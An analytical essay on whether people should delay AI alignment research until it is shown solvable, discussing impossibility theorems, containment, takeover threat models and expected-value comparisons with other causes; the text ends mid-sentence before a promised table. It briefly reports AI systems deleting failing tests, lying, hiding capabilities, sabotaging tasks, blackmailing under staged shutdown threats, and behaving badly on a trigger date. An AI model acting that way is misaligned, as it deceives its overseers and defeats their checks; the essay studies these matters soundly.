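# Should alignment research wait until strong misalignment is ruled out? Weighing alignment against other uses of limited time

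## The question and what "strong misalignment" means

AI alignment is technical research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when those systems are more capable than people. Many alignment researchers fear that powerful AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take permanent control of the future. Other people doubt that the field can succeed at all, and some of them conclude that alignment research should become a priority only once someone has shown that it can work, or at least that it probably can.

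That conclusion affects career choices. A person with technical training and about ten working years to give to altruistic work could spend them on alignment. She could also spend them on preventing pandemics, or on getting malaria treatment to children, where people know more about what works. She does not know when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or whether anyone's research could make it safe. The dispute is over how much weight to give the last of these doubts.

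### The terms

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the problem as building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". The word "try" separates aims from skill. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a program so that it passes its tests. If the assistant works on the program and fails, it is only weak, but if it deletes the failing tests, it is misaligned, because it has pursued a goal other than the programmer's.

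Misalignment in this sense already exists, mostly on a small scale. CeSIA gives the early example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users soon taught it to post abuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes more alarming cases, in which advanced models lied, hid capabilities, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. CSIS cautions that many of these cases come from experiments in which researchers gave a model a goal and then deliberately introduced conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown. They are much better evidence of what a model can do under staged pressure than of how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

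Most of the worry begins at the level of capability called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) uses the term for a computer system as capable as humans at any task. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* sets a lower bar, where AGI may surpass people at "a wide range of important tasks". A system that outperforms scientists and programmers but cannot fix a sink would be AGI only under the second definition. Superintelligence means ability far beyond that of the best humans.

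AI timelines are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For example, in a survey by Grace and colleagues, which Thompson cites, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The level matters as much as the dates, since the same researcher can give much earlier dates for a less demanding level.

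The remaining terms come from economics. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected value of 20 lives, which is more than saving 15 for certain. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of work does, given what others will do anyway. The first doctor in a village may save dozens of lives a year and the tenth hardly any, even if both are equally good at the job. Opportunity cost is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over the next best option. For the person with ten years, the opportunity cost of alignment research is what she would have achieved in her alternative work, the best altruistic project open to her outside alignment.

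Put together, these give her a comparison. Let Δp be the amount by which her ten years would raise the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, V the value of avoiding it, and A the value of what her alternative work would achieve. On expected value alone, alignment is the better choice when

Δp × V > A.

The claim that alignment research is futile is about Δp. If Δp is zero, the left-hand side is zero however large V is. People who argue for alignment work often begin by pointing out that V may be enormous, but that doesn't answer the futility claim.

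### One hypothesis under that name

The phrase "strong misalignment" has no settled use. In this report, it means the hypothesis that advanced AI will be catastrophically misaligned whatever alignment research people do in the time available. It is defined this way because Δp is then zero for every alignment researcher, however talented. "Strong" refers to the scope of the claim, not how hostile the AI's goals are.

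In this definition, "catastrophically" refers to human extinction and outcomes about as bad, such as people permanently losing control of their future, so it excludes the cases of Tay and the coding assistant. "Whatever alignment research people do" covers every programme that anyone could carry out, including those nobody has thought of yet. "The time available" runs from now until developers build AI able to cause such a catastrophe, so its length depends partly on how fast companies and governments choose to go. The hypothesis concerns only what happens if somebody builds such AI, and leaves open whether anybody has to.

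A strong-misalignment world is one in which the hypothesis is true. In an easy world, alignment succeeds without the extra work under consideration. In a research-sensitive world, extra alignment research changes the chance of success. This is the only kind of world where Δp is above zero, so the researcher's marginal contribution is zero in both easy and strong-misalignment worlds, even though the outcomes for humanity are very different.

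In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic similarly distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The match is close but imperfect, because Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is one where safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", whereas strong misalignment can be true even if the problem is solvable. For example, alignment might have a solution that takes forty years to find, while dangerous AI arrives in ten.

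The "solvability-first rule" here means the proposal to give alignment research priority only after someone has disproven strong misalignment or shown it to be unlikely. Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a reason for a rule like this, which is that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.

### Four claims that people run together

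Someone who hears that "alignment won't work" may have heard any of these:

1. Alignment is impossible in principle.
2. Alignment is possible, but not in the time available.
3. Misalignment is the default outcome unless researchers make major advances.
4. Misalignment will occur, but it will not be catastrophic.

The claims that alignment is impossible and that there is too little time would each make research futile, if true in a strict enough form. The claim about defaults is a reason to do more research. The claim that misalignment is survivable weakens the case for alignment work because less harm would be at stake.

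#### Impossible in principle

Yampolskiy makes the impossibility claim most explicitly. He writes that "the AI control problem is not solvable", and that people can hope for safer AI but "ultimately not 100% safe AI". His preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020) made much the same case two years earlier. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, in Scientific American, argues more bluntly that AI safety researchers "are attempting the impossible" because of the scale of the possibilities they would have to cover.

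The standard in Yampolskiy's statement is complete safety in the hardest case he can specify, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Research could fall short of that standard and still matter a great deal. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of failing catastrophically. Humanity's chance of getting through a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If research cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, that chance would rise to about 99%. The system still wouldn't be 100% safe, but that research would be among the most valuable ever done.

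Yampolskiy could reply with his claim that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is true of outcomes, since people either survive or they don't. But a person choosing a career can only affect the probability of survival, which comes in degrees.

Control and alignment are also different. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He gives the example of a baby, which controls nothing but has far more capable parents who look after its interests. Parents are roughly aligned with their children. So one could accept that people cannot control a superintelligence and still think it worth trying to build one that serves them well.

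He has separate arguments against aligning AI with human values. People's values conflict with one another, and an observer cannot uniquely determine a person's goals from her behaviour, because many combinations of goals and reasoning errors would produce the same actions. These arguments apply more strongly to loading the values of all humanity into a machine than to making a system do what its developers or users intend, which is the narrower aim of alignment research as defined above.

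In the same paper Yampolskiy says that "we currently do not know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that it has no solution. The fairest reading is probably that he has many arguments for impossibility but regards none of them as a complete proof covering every method. Concluding that strong misalignment is true would require a further premise, that no research people could carry out would lower the chance of catastrophe. That premise does not follow from perfect safety being unattainable.

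#### Possible, but not in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known pessimists about AI. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, though people sometimes assume he doesn't. "I am not saying that the problem of aligning superintelligence is unsolvable in principle", he said in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He expects that people could solve it "with unlimited time and unlimited retries".

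The argument depends as much on retries as on time. Engineers normally learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next model is safer. If a sufficiently capable AI fails in the way Yudkowsky fears, nobody is left to investigate. Researchers can still experiment on weaker systems, but on this view some of the worst problems appear only in systems strong enough to be dangerous, so the alignment method has to work the first time it is used on one. It also has to be ready before somebody else builds such a system without it.

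His organisation has acted on this view. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had concluded alignment research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it had turned to informing policymakers and the public. In its strategy statement from earlier that year, MIRI (2024) put this more mildly, saying it was "very unlikely" that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

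MIRI's prediction that alignment research is "very unlikely to succeed in time" applies only if governments do not jointly suspend frontier AI research, which would allow more time. MIRI also continued to support some alignment research, which suggests it did not think the work worthless. Its prediction is about the field's current course. Strong misalignment is the stricter claim that no change in the amount or quality of research would change the outcome. People at MIRI come close to that claim, closer than Yampolskiy's official thesis does, but they stop short of it because they leave a small chance of success that more work could raise.

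#### The default without major advances

Barnett and Gillen (2024) state their conditional prediction in their title, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*. Both worked at MIRI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity.

Barnett and Gillen's argument concerns AI that can carry out large scientific projects, on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify it by its outcome. An AI that can reach that outcome despite unforeseen obstacles will behave as though it is pursuing goals. It will also have to learn new facts and skills, so it will come to differ from the system its developers tested. Developers shape its goals by rewarding and correcting its behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Barnett and Gillen conclude that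 the AI will probably pursue something its developers did not intend, that it will be hard to supervise or contain, and that the result will be catastrophic.

Each step is open to dispute, and the two authors say they have probably made mistakes, perhaps serious ones. More importantly for the question of futility, they write that "It is not impossible to create an aligned or safely constrained powerful AI", though they think it unlikely with current methods. They hope the report will steer researchers towards approaches that would still work for extremely powerful systems.

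This argument is easy to confuse with the lack-of-time claim, which also requires the premise that nobody will make the fundamental advances before powerful AI arrives. Barnett and Gillen expressly decline to speculate about such advances, so anyone who adds that premise needs separate evidence for it. Without it, their argument resembles a warning that a bridge will collapse unless engineers redesign it, and gives little reason to stop alignment research.

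#### Misaligned but survivable

Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might give no weight to human welfare, but he writes that misalignment and vast disparities in strength "are not enough to guarantee catastrophe".

He starts from a small game in which a superintelligence that exists to make paperclips needs zinc, which humans own. It can trade for the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, the humans can punish it or not. Its best outcome is stealing without punishment, followed by trading, then stealing with punishment. The humans will punish it if doing so harms them less than the theft would. In that case, the machine can predict the punishment, and trading becomes its better option.

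Thompson then considers cases where humans are weaker. If they can no longer punish the superintelligence, they may still be able to flee to a rival one, so the local one limits what it takes in order to keep them. If there is no rival, a patient superintelligence still benefits from leaving people productive, like a ruler who expects to collect taxes next year. If it has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, so it has to compensate them in advance. He concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is short-sighted.

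In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez draws on biology and history to reach a more confident conclusion, that AGI, "even if misaligned, is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans". He argues that creatures with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other, as humans do with bees, jellyfish and plankton. He adds that greater power makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so power alone is no reason to expect destruction more often.

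Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold. Thompson argues that humans would be safe because their output is worth having. But if a superintelligence could make everything it wanted more efficiently by itself, using land and energy that people now use, it would lose that incentive to keep them productive. Brennan-Marquez relies on how often outcomes in nature are peaceful, but his category of indifference includes rainforest species that people have wiped out unintentionally. His count of peaceful cases also relies on sea creatures, which live where people do not, so it is a doubtful guide to how a much stronger newcomer would treat those whose land and energy it could use.

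If the survivability claim is nevertheless correct, then strong misalignment is false, since the catastrophe in its definition does not occur. Alignment research would still have a purpose, because Thompson's humans fare worse with each extension of the model, and some of them live under a machine autocrat. A person could reasonably want to prevent that, but she would have less harm to prevent, so her alternative work could more easily be the better use of her time.

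### High risk is different from futility

In two illustrative cases, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80%. Another 5,000 years of researchers' work would lower it to 60% in the first case but wouldn't change it in the second.

Ten years is one five-hundredth of that effort. If everyone contributed equally, her share in the more hopeful case would be 0.04 percentage points, or a 1-in-2,500 chance of making the difference. With eight billion people alive, that is 3.2 million lives saved in expectation. In the other case, the expected number is zero. She could not tell which case she was in from the 80% risk alone.

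A little algebra gives the general relation. Let s be the probability of strong misalignment, and r the risk of catastrophe, before any extra research, if strong misalignment is false. The total risk R is then

R = s + (1 − s) × r.

Many combinations of s and r produce the same R. The most that alignment research could ever remove is R − s, the part of the risk that does not come from strong misalignment. For an illustrative total of 80%:

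| Chance of strong misalignment (s) | Risk if it is false (r) | Total risk (R) | Most that research could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80 points |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 30 points |
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 0 points |

A person's overall estimate of doom, R, therefore gives only an upper limit on s, her probability of strong misalignment. A low estimate is no more informative about sensitivity than a high one. An optimist who puts the total risk at 5% might think all of it comes from strong misalignment, in which case alignment research would be useless by her estimate.

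Some researchers hold a view like the top row of the table. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who writes that risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks it could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. The figure is his judgement, and it combines the effects of government coordination and technical research, so it does not show what alignment researchers could achieve alone. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, cautions optimists: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

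### What would count as disproof, or as showing it unlikely

Either disproof or improbability could trigger the solvability-first rule, and both are harder to define for strong misalignment than for an ordinary scientific hypothesis.

A single counterexample would disprove the strong misalignment hypothesis, which covers all the research that people could do in the time available. As Yudkowsky writes in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." The counterexample would have to be a research programme that works on sufficiently powerful AI and finishes before anyone builds such AI without it. An aligned chatbot does not qualify, because the hypothesis concerns systems able to cause a catastrophe. A mathematical proof that aligned superintelligence can exist would refute the claim that alignment is impossible, but not the claim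 that there is too little time. The surest way to know that a programme qualifies is to build the AI and survive, and by then it is too late to use the rule to decide whether to do alignment research.

A proof that some method works for the systems developers actually build would rule out strong misalignment earlier, but it would have to rest on assumptions about those systems and their surroundings that people could reasonably doubt. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can refer either to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or to "I can’t see any way to do that". "Disproven" can likewise mean that somebody has proved a method works, or only that somebody sees a promising way to proceed where nobody saw one before. The second happens fairly often in research, but it refutes only the claim that nobody can see a way.

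"Shown unlikely" is the more practical trigger, since it requires only evidence that lowers the probability. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely the evidence is if strong misalignment is false than if it is true. Suppose a person starts with a 30% probability of strong misalignment. Current models then pass a safety test, and she thinks they had a 90% chance of passing if strong misalignment is false and an 80% chance if it is true. By Bayes' rule, she should lower her probability to about 28%. If she had put those chances at 90% and 10%, she should have lowered it to below 5%.

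Most evidence from present systems may be weak. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful AI exists. If so, good behaviour in today's models is nearly as likely in a strong-misalignment world as in an easy one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, compares possible levels of difficulty to the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, a question about computation that has been unsolved for half a century. He thinks little evidence so far rules out the Apollo level, though he is "somewhat skeptical" of the P versus NP level. Apollo was expensive but succeeded, so a world at that level could well be research-sensitive. Hubinger's doubts about the P versus NP level are a considered opinion, and the rule doesn't make clear whether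 that counts as having "shown" anything.

"Unlikely" is also vague, since it could mean a probability below 50%, 10% or 1%. Someone who puts the probability of strong misalignment at 30% could start alignment research immediately under the 50% threshold, but would have to wait under the other two, perhaps for most of her ten years.

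## The argument for settling solvability first

The solvability-first rule could keep a person out of alignment research for years, so it needs a good argument. Yampolskiy gives one near the start of his 2022 article, in almost the same words as in *On Controllability of AI*. With one unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. Computer scientists normally show that a problem is not one of the unsolvable ones before they invest in solving it.
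2. Nobody has shown that the problem of controlling highly capable AI is solvable.
3. Work on a problem that turns out to be unsolvable is wasted.
4. So people should settle whether AI control is solvable before they invest in it.

The premise about waste is implicit in his advice to show that the problem is solvable "so as not to waste precious resources". The conclusion does not follow without it, since people can have good reasons to work on a problem they will never fully solve. He writes about control, which includes confining an AI as well as shaping its aims. But he describes alignment as the most investigated approach to control, so the argument covers alignment research too.

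### Do computer scientists check first?

The opening premise reflects a real practice in computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve certain problems, and computer scientists have since identified many more. If a client asks a programmer for a tool that detects every infinite loop in any program, she should turn down the job, and she can cite a theorem showing that it is impossible. Comparing a new problem with those known to be impossible takes little effort and can save years of work.

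Yampolskiy wants somebody to show first that the alignment problem is solvable, but researchers often start work on a problem without knowing this. The best-known case is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has proved that the usual axioms of mathematics are strong enough to settle it. Computer scientists work on it anyway, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. Computer scientists' failed attempts have been useful, because they now know that several families of methods cannot work.

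Program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, is a closer comparison. No general method can verify every program, but engineers still verify particular ones. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as specified. seL4 had fewer than ten thousand lines of code, which the team designed to be easy to verify. Verification is slow and expensive, and Yampolskiy is right that companies release most software without attempting it, but the seL4 team did not wait for a proof that it would succeed before starting.

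He cites Turing's paper and an anthology of classic papers on undecidability to support the claim about standard practice. These show that unsolvable problems exist, which nobody disputes, but they are not evidence about how researchers choose what to work on.

It is also unclear how anyone would apply the check to AI control. Turing could prove his result because he had an exact definition of an algorithm. To prove that staying "safely in control", as Yampolskiy puts it, is possible or impossible, someone would first have to define "safely" and "control" mathematically. Alignment researchers do some of that work, so a strict rule against funding them until the question is settled would also delay settling it.

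### Does the missing proof count against solvability?

The premise that nobody has proved AI control solvable is true. Yampolskiy reviewed earlier writing on the question and found no rigorous proof that control is unsolvable either.

The lack of a proof that alignment is solvable is evidence against solvability only to the extent that somebody would have found one by now if the problem were solvable. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable and that, if it is, researchers had only a 2% chance of proving it by today. Learning that they haven't should lower her estimate from 50% to about 49.5%.

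Yampolskiy quotes Paul Christiano's similar point that early failures "don't provide much evidence of the difficulty of the problem" unless they lead to proofs of impossibility. Christiano adds that researchers usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. If so, a lack of results becomes more worrying as the field gets older. He answers that a problem with no clean solution is probably a messy one, which takes more effort but breaks down into many fairly easy tasks. He gives no proof of this hopeful guess.

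Engineers rarely prove that a problem is solvable before they start work on it. Nobody had conclusive evidence that people could build a powered aeroplane until someone built one. Yampolskiy says that the proof he wants would "ideally" be constructive, meaning that it would show how to solve the problem. If the rule required a constructive proof, nobody could start on the problem until somebody had solved it.

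He also places the burden of proof on people who claim that control is possible. An alignment researcher can do her work without claiming that, as long as she thinks it has a reasonable chance of helping, as a doctor does when she tests a new drug. The burden fits AI companies much better, because a company that builds a superintelligence puts everyone at risk and should first show that it can control what it builds. Yampolskiy takes the missing proof as a sign of the "inherent dangers of the proposition to create superhuman intelligence". That is a good reason not to build one, but it hardly justifies avoiding research on how to make one safe, especially if companies are going to build one anyway.

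### What the impossibility theorems prove

Yampolskiy argues that established theorems from many fields already show that complete control is impossible. The most important come from the theory of computation and all go back to Turing's halting problem.

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether any program would halt on any input. A programmer could then write a new program, called Contrary, that takes a program's text as input and runs the checker to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program would halt, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so no checker can be right about every program. Mathematicians call a question undecidable when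 no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, a hospital might want to check that the software in a drug pump never delivers more than 5 units. For any calculation, someone could write a pump program that carries out the calculation and then, if it finishes, delivers 6 units. A checker that correctly sorted all pump programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also reveal which calculations finish, which Turing proved is impossible.

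Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to superintelligence in 2021. Their proof, which Yampolskiy quotes, concerns a procedure that decides whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans. They describe a program that runs a calculation and harms humans if the calculation finishes. A procedure that always recognised harmful programs would solve the halting problem, so none can exist. Perfect containment would need such a procedure to stop harmful programs and let harmless ones run, so they conclude that no algorithm can perfectly contain every program.

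Some readers take this to mean that people cannot build a safe superintelligence. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, presents the proof as showing that perfect containment of a superintelligent AI is "fundamentally impossible". But a proof that no procedure can judge every program leaves open whether somebody can write a particular program and know that it is safe. Here is a pump program:

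```
wanted = choose_dose(patient_data)
dose = min(wanted, 5)
deliver(dose)
```

The program calculates a dose, reduces it to 5 units if it is higher, delivers it and stops. Nobody needs to understand `choose_dose` to see that the pump will never deliver more than 5 units. `choose_dose` could be a huge neural network, or one of the calculations that no checker can predict. If it never finishes, the pump delivers nothing. It is easy to check from the three lines of code that this program respects the limit, even though no procedure can sort all pump programs into safe and unsafe.

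A hospital could also use a cautious checker, which approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program respects the limit. Rice's theorem allows such a checker, which will reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The theorem does not settle the important question for AI, which is whether any program useful enough to build would also be simple enough to approve.

The example is much easier than alignment in two ways. First, "never more than 5 units" is an exact condition, while nobody knows how to write "do what the developers intend" as a line of code. Even this exact condition doesn't guarantee the patient's safety, since five units might kill a child and an adult might die if the pump delivers nothing. Second, the guarantee depends on `choose_dose` having no other way to reach the pump's motor, and a superintelligence might find one.

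Yampolskiy knows that Rice's theorem covers all programs at once. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that researchers do not have to control whatever machine they are handed, because they can design it themselves. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but disputes it in practice. He says that a leading machine-learning conference may attract over 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, and he infers about a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first AGI. Assuming they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he raises this to about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance that humanity will have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

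Conference attendance is a weak guide to who will build AGI, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Even if careless people build an AI, it is still one particular program, which others may be able to analyse. The estimate also depends on how many people work on safety. If safety-minded researchers made up 10% of the field instead of 1%, the same calculation would give them a 53% chance of building AGI first, which would be a reason to recruit more of them.

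Russell's own remarks contain a better objection. He excludes methods "that guarantee we won't understand how they work", such as brain emulation and simulated evolution. Companies train today's AI systems on vast amounts of data instead of writing out their rules, and nobody can read a trained network the way one can read the pump program. Developers may therefore end up with something like a machine from outer space, even though they made it. Research could still settle, either way, whether they can learn to understand such systems or build ones they understand.

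In one of Yampolskiy's own proofs, a person orders an obedient AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no AI can follow every order a person could give. This is correct, but the limitation is minor, since the AI could reply that the order makes no sense. He also argues that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will decide, because a person who could would be just as intelligent. That seems right too, but safety may not require such predictions. An amateur playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she can still predict that the moves will be legal and that she will lose.

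Haider also draws on Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. In Haider's example, an AI that takes only actions it can prove to have good consequences has to design a more powerful successor, but it cannot prove that the successor's reasoning will always be reliable. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a chain of AI systems, each with proof that the next is safe. However, people also cannot prove that the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent from those axioms alone, and they still trust mathematics when they build bridges.

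### How hard is checking a real system?

Undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory and their owners can turn them off after an hour, so one could in principle try every case. But even a small network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has too many cases to check, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects recent theorems about whether cleverer methods can avoid this explosion. Agarwal (2026) proved that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all the inputs of a simple feed-forward network is NP-hard, so every known method takes impossibly long on some large cases. For systems powerful enough to run any program, Agarwal found that the question is undecidable, as expected from Rice's theorem. Agarwal also showed that no finite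 number of tests can, in general, certify a system that may meet an unlimited range of situations. For example, a model could pass a million tests and still behave badly the first time it reads that the year is 2031.

Yao (2025) identified settings where checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. In such settings, a single input that makes the system misbehave proves it unsafe, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no such input exists. Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They found that checking even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

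All of these results concern the worst case, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in practice. Finding the shortest route through a long list of addresses is also NP-hard, yet delivery firms routinely plan good routes. Großmann agrees that the theorems do not make every restricted system or property hard to check, but he replies that the worst case is the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold in rare situations as well as typical ones. His reply is stronger when there is an opponent. Nobody arranges addresses to defeat a route planner, but hackers look for inputs on which a safety measure fails, and a misaligned AI might do so too.

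Ball and colleagues (2026) studied filters, which companies use to block dangerous requests before they reach a model. They constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also found settings where filtering the model's answers is intractable. These results count against relying on a safety filter to protect a model that would otherwise help with anything. They could also be a reason to do more alignment research, because if a separate filter cannot recognise harmful requests, the model itself has to be unwilling to help with them.

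Developers may also produce an aligned system without being able to prove that it is aligned. Entering the age of superintelligence that way would be uncomfortable but not catastrophic, and research that made this outcome more likely would have a positive Δp.

### Großmann's three claims

The hardness results support one of three claims that Großmann makes about alignment. He argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable even when defined, and that solving it would not be enough to keep society safe.

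On definition, he agrees with Yampolskiy that people's values conflict and are hard to infer from behaviour, and he adds that values change, partly because people use AI. Even "intention" can refer to an instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed afterwards. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000. Its developers might have been delighted, but if transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call the invention misaligned.

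These difficulties matter less for preventing catastrophe, because people who disagree about nearly everything else still do not want an AI to kill them. Großmann anticipates this reply and says it assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society can spread and combine in ways nobody foresees. He is right that some disasters would take everyone by surprise, but people can foresee others, such as an AI seizing weapons or disabling its own off switch, and developers can aim to prevent those without a complete theory of human values.

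He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. He concedes that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But he warns that nearly perfect alignment may not be good enough. For example, a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. If a failing system can copy itself, one failure may cause a great deal of harm.

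Finally, he claims that aligned systems can still do damage together, or through their effects on institutions. He describes research on predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. He also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that nobody had established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

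None of the three claims amounts to strong misalignment. Someone could accept that alignment is vague, impossible to guarantee and insufficient, and still think that another decade of research would make a catastrophe less likely. Großmann himself writes that alignment research has value and that technical alignment should "complement, rather than substitute for" political and social measures.

### Is the work wasted if the problem is unsolvable?

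The premise about waste is the weakest part of Yampolskiy's argument, and he contradicts it. On the last page before the references, he writes that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts" and that this is much better than doing nothing. If he is right, alignment research is worthwhile even though the problem, as he defines it, has no solution.

The premise would be true if partial progress achieved nothing, as with a bridge that reaches only nine-tenths of the way across a river. Yampolskiy thinks that partial control is likely to be insufficient in most cases, and there is a good argument for his view. If the risk of catastrophe stays above zero every year, however small, then catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough period, and safety research only postpones it.

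But AI safety work could postpone catastrophe for a very long time. At the illustrative yearly risk of 0.01% from the previous section, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 6,900 years. Hundreds of generations would live in that time, and some of them might find ways to reduce the risk further. Work on AI safety would be wasted only if it could not even delay catastrophe. The impossibility theorems do not show that delay is impossible, because they concern guarantees of safety.

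### What the proponents recommend

Yampolskiy, Haider and Großmann call AI control impossible, but all three think that AI is dangerous and that people should do something about it. None of them suggests that people who give up on perfect alignment should switch to an unrelated cause such as malaria. Yampolskiy compares his results to the incompleteness theorems, which showed that mathematics has limits but did not stop mathematicians from working. He says that safety researchers should not use his findings as an excuse to give up, and he calls for more effort and funding. He also wants people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on AI. Haider would move resources from complete containment to managing risk, with human oversight, monitoring of AI systems while they run, and verification where it is feasible. Großmann wants investment now in making institutions more resilient, because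 waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come could delay measures that people already need.

Other proponents want to use an impossibility proof to restrict AI. A proof that nobody can control AGI might give governments an overwhelming reason to forbid it. Physicists would have had a similar reason to cancel the first nuclear test in 1945 if they had found that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it could not. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that an impossibility result would help people to coordinate, since "no one wants to build an unaligned AI system".

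A few independent researchers are trying to prove that AGI cannot be kept safe. They argue that an AI can stay aligned only by measuring its effects on the world and correcting its mistakes, and that it can never measure more than a small part of those effects, so the rest would accumulate. They expect AI and the machinery that maintains it to create conditions in which people cannot live, over perhaps several centuries. If the proof succeeded, they would want the field to stop trying to make AGI safe and work on preventing anyone from building it.

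Critics reply that an aligned and highly capable AI would notice this drift and act to prevent it. The proponents answer that no system can detect and correct all of its own side effects. That is probably true, but it does not follow that the uncorrected effects would be lethal. A thermostat, for example, measures only a room's temperature, yet it keeps the room warm enough to live in. A proof would have to show that some of the effects an AI cannot control would kill people, and it would need premises about the physical world as well as about computation. The physicists of 1945 could rely on a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. There is no comparable theory of superintelligence, so a company could dispute the premises and keep building.

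Even a valid impossibility proof would cover only the methods that fit its definitions. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says that when someone proves that one kind of method can't solve a problem, he looks carefully at other kinds. Impossibility results are still worth looking for, because they show researchers which approaches to drop, and a strong enough one could change what governments allow. The search would need only a few mathematicians and a small part of the field's budget, and alignment researchers could continue their work in the meantime.

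## How the value of alignment work depends on how hard alignment is

The impossibility theorems don't show whether alignment research can succeed in time, so a person with ten working years has to decide how to spend them while unsure. How much doubt she can tolerate depends on what else she could do with those years.

### The break-even point

As before, let s be the probability of strong misalignment. Let g be the good that a year of alignment research does if strong misalignment is false, and let a be the good that a year of her alternative work does. If strong misalignment is true, the year of alignment research achieves nothing, so its expected value is (1 − s) × g. On expected value, she should choose alignment when

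(1 − s)g > a,

which is the same as

s < 1 − a/g.

The same reasoning applies outside AI. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the same rule for any problem that may be impossible. If the probability that a problem is solvable is p, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if everybody knew it was solvable.

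The amount of doubt she can accept therefore depends on the ratio of g to a. For some illustrative ratios:

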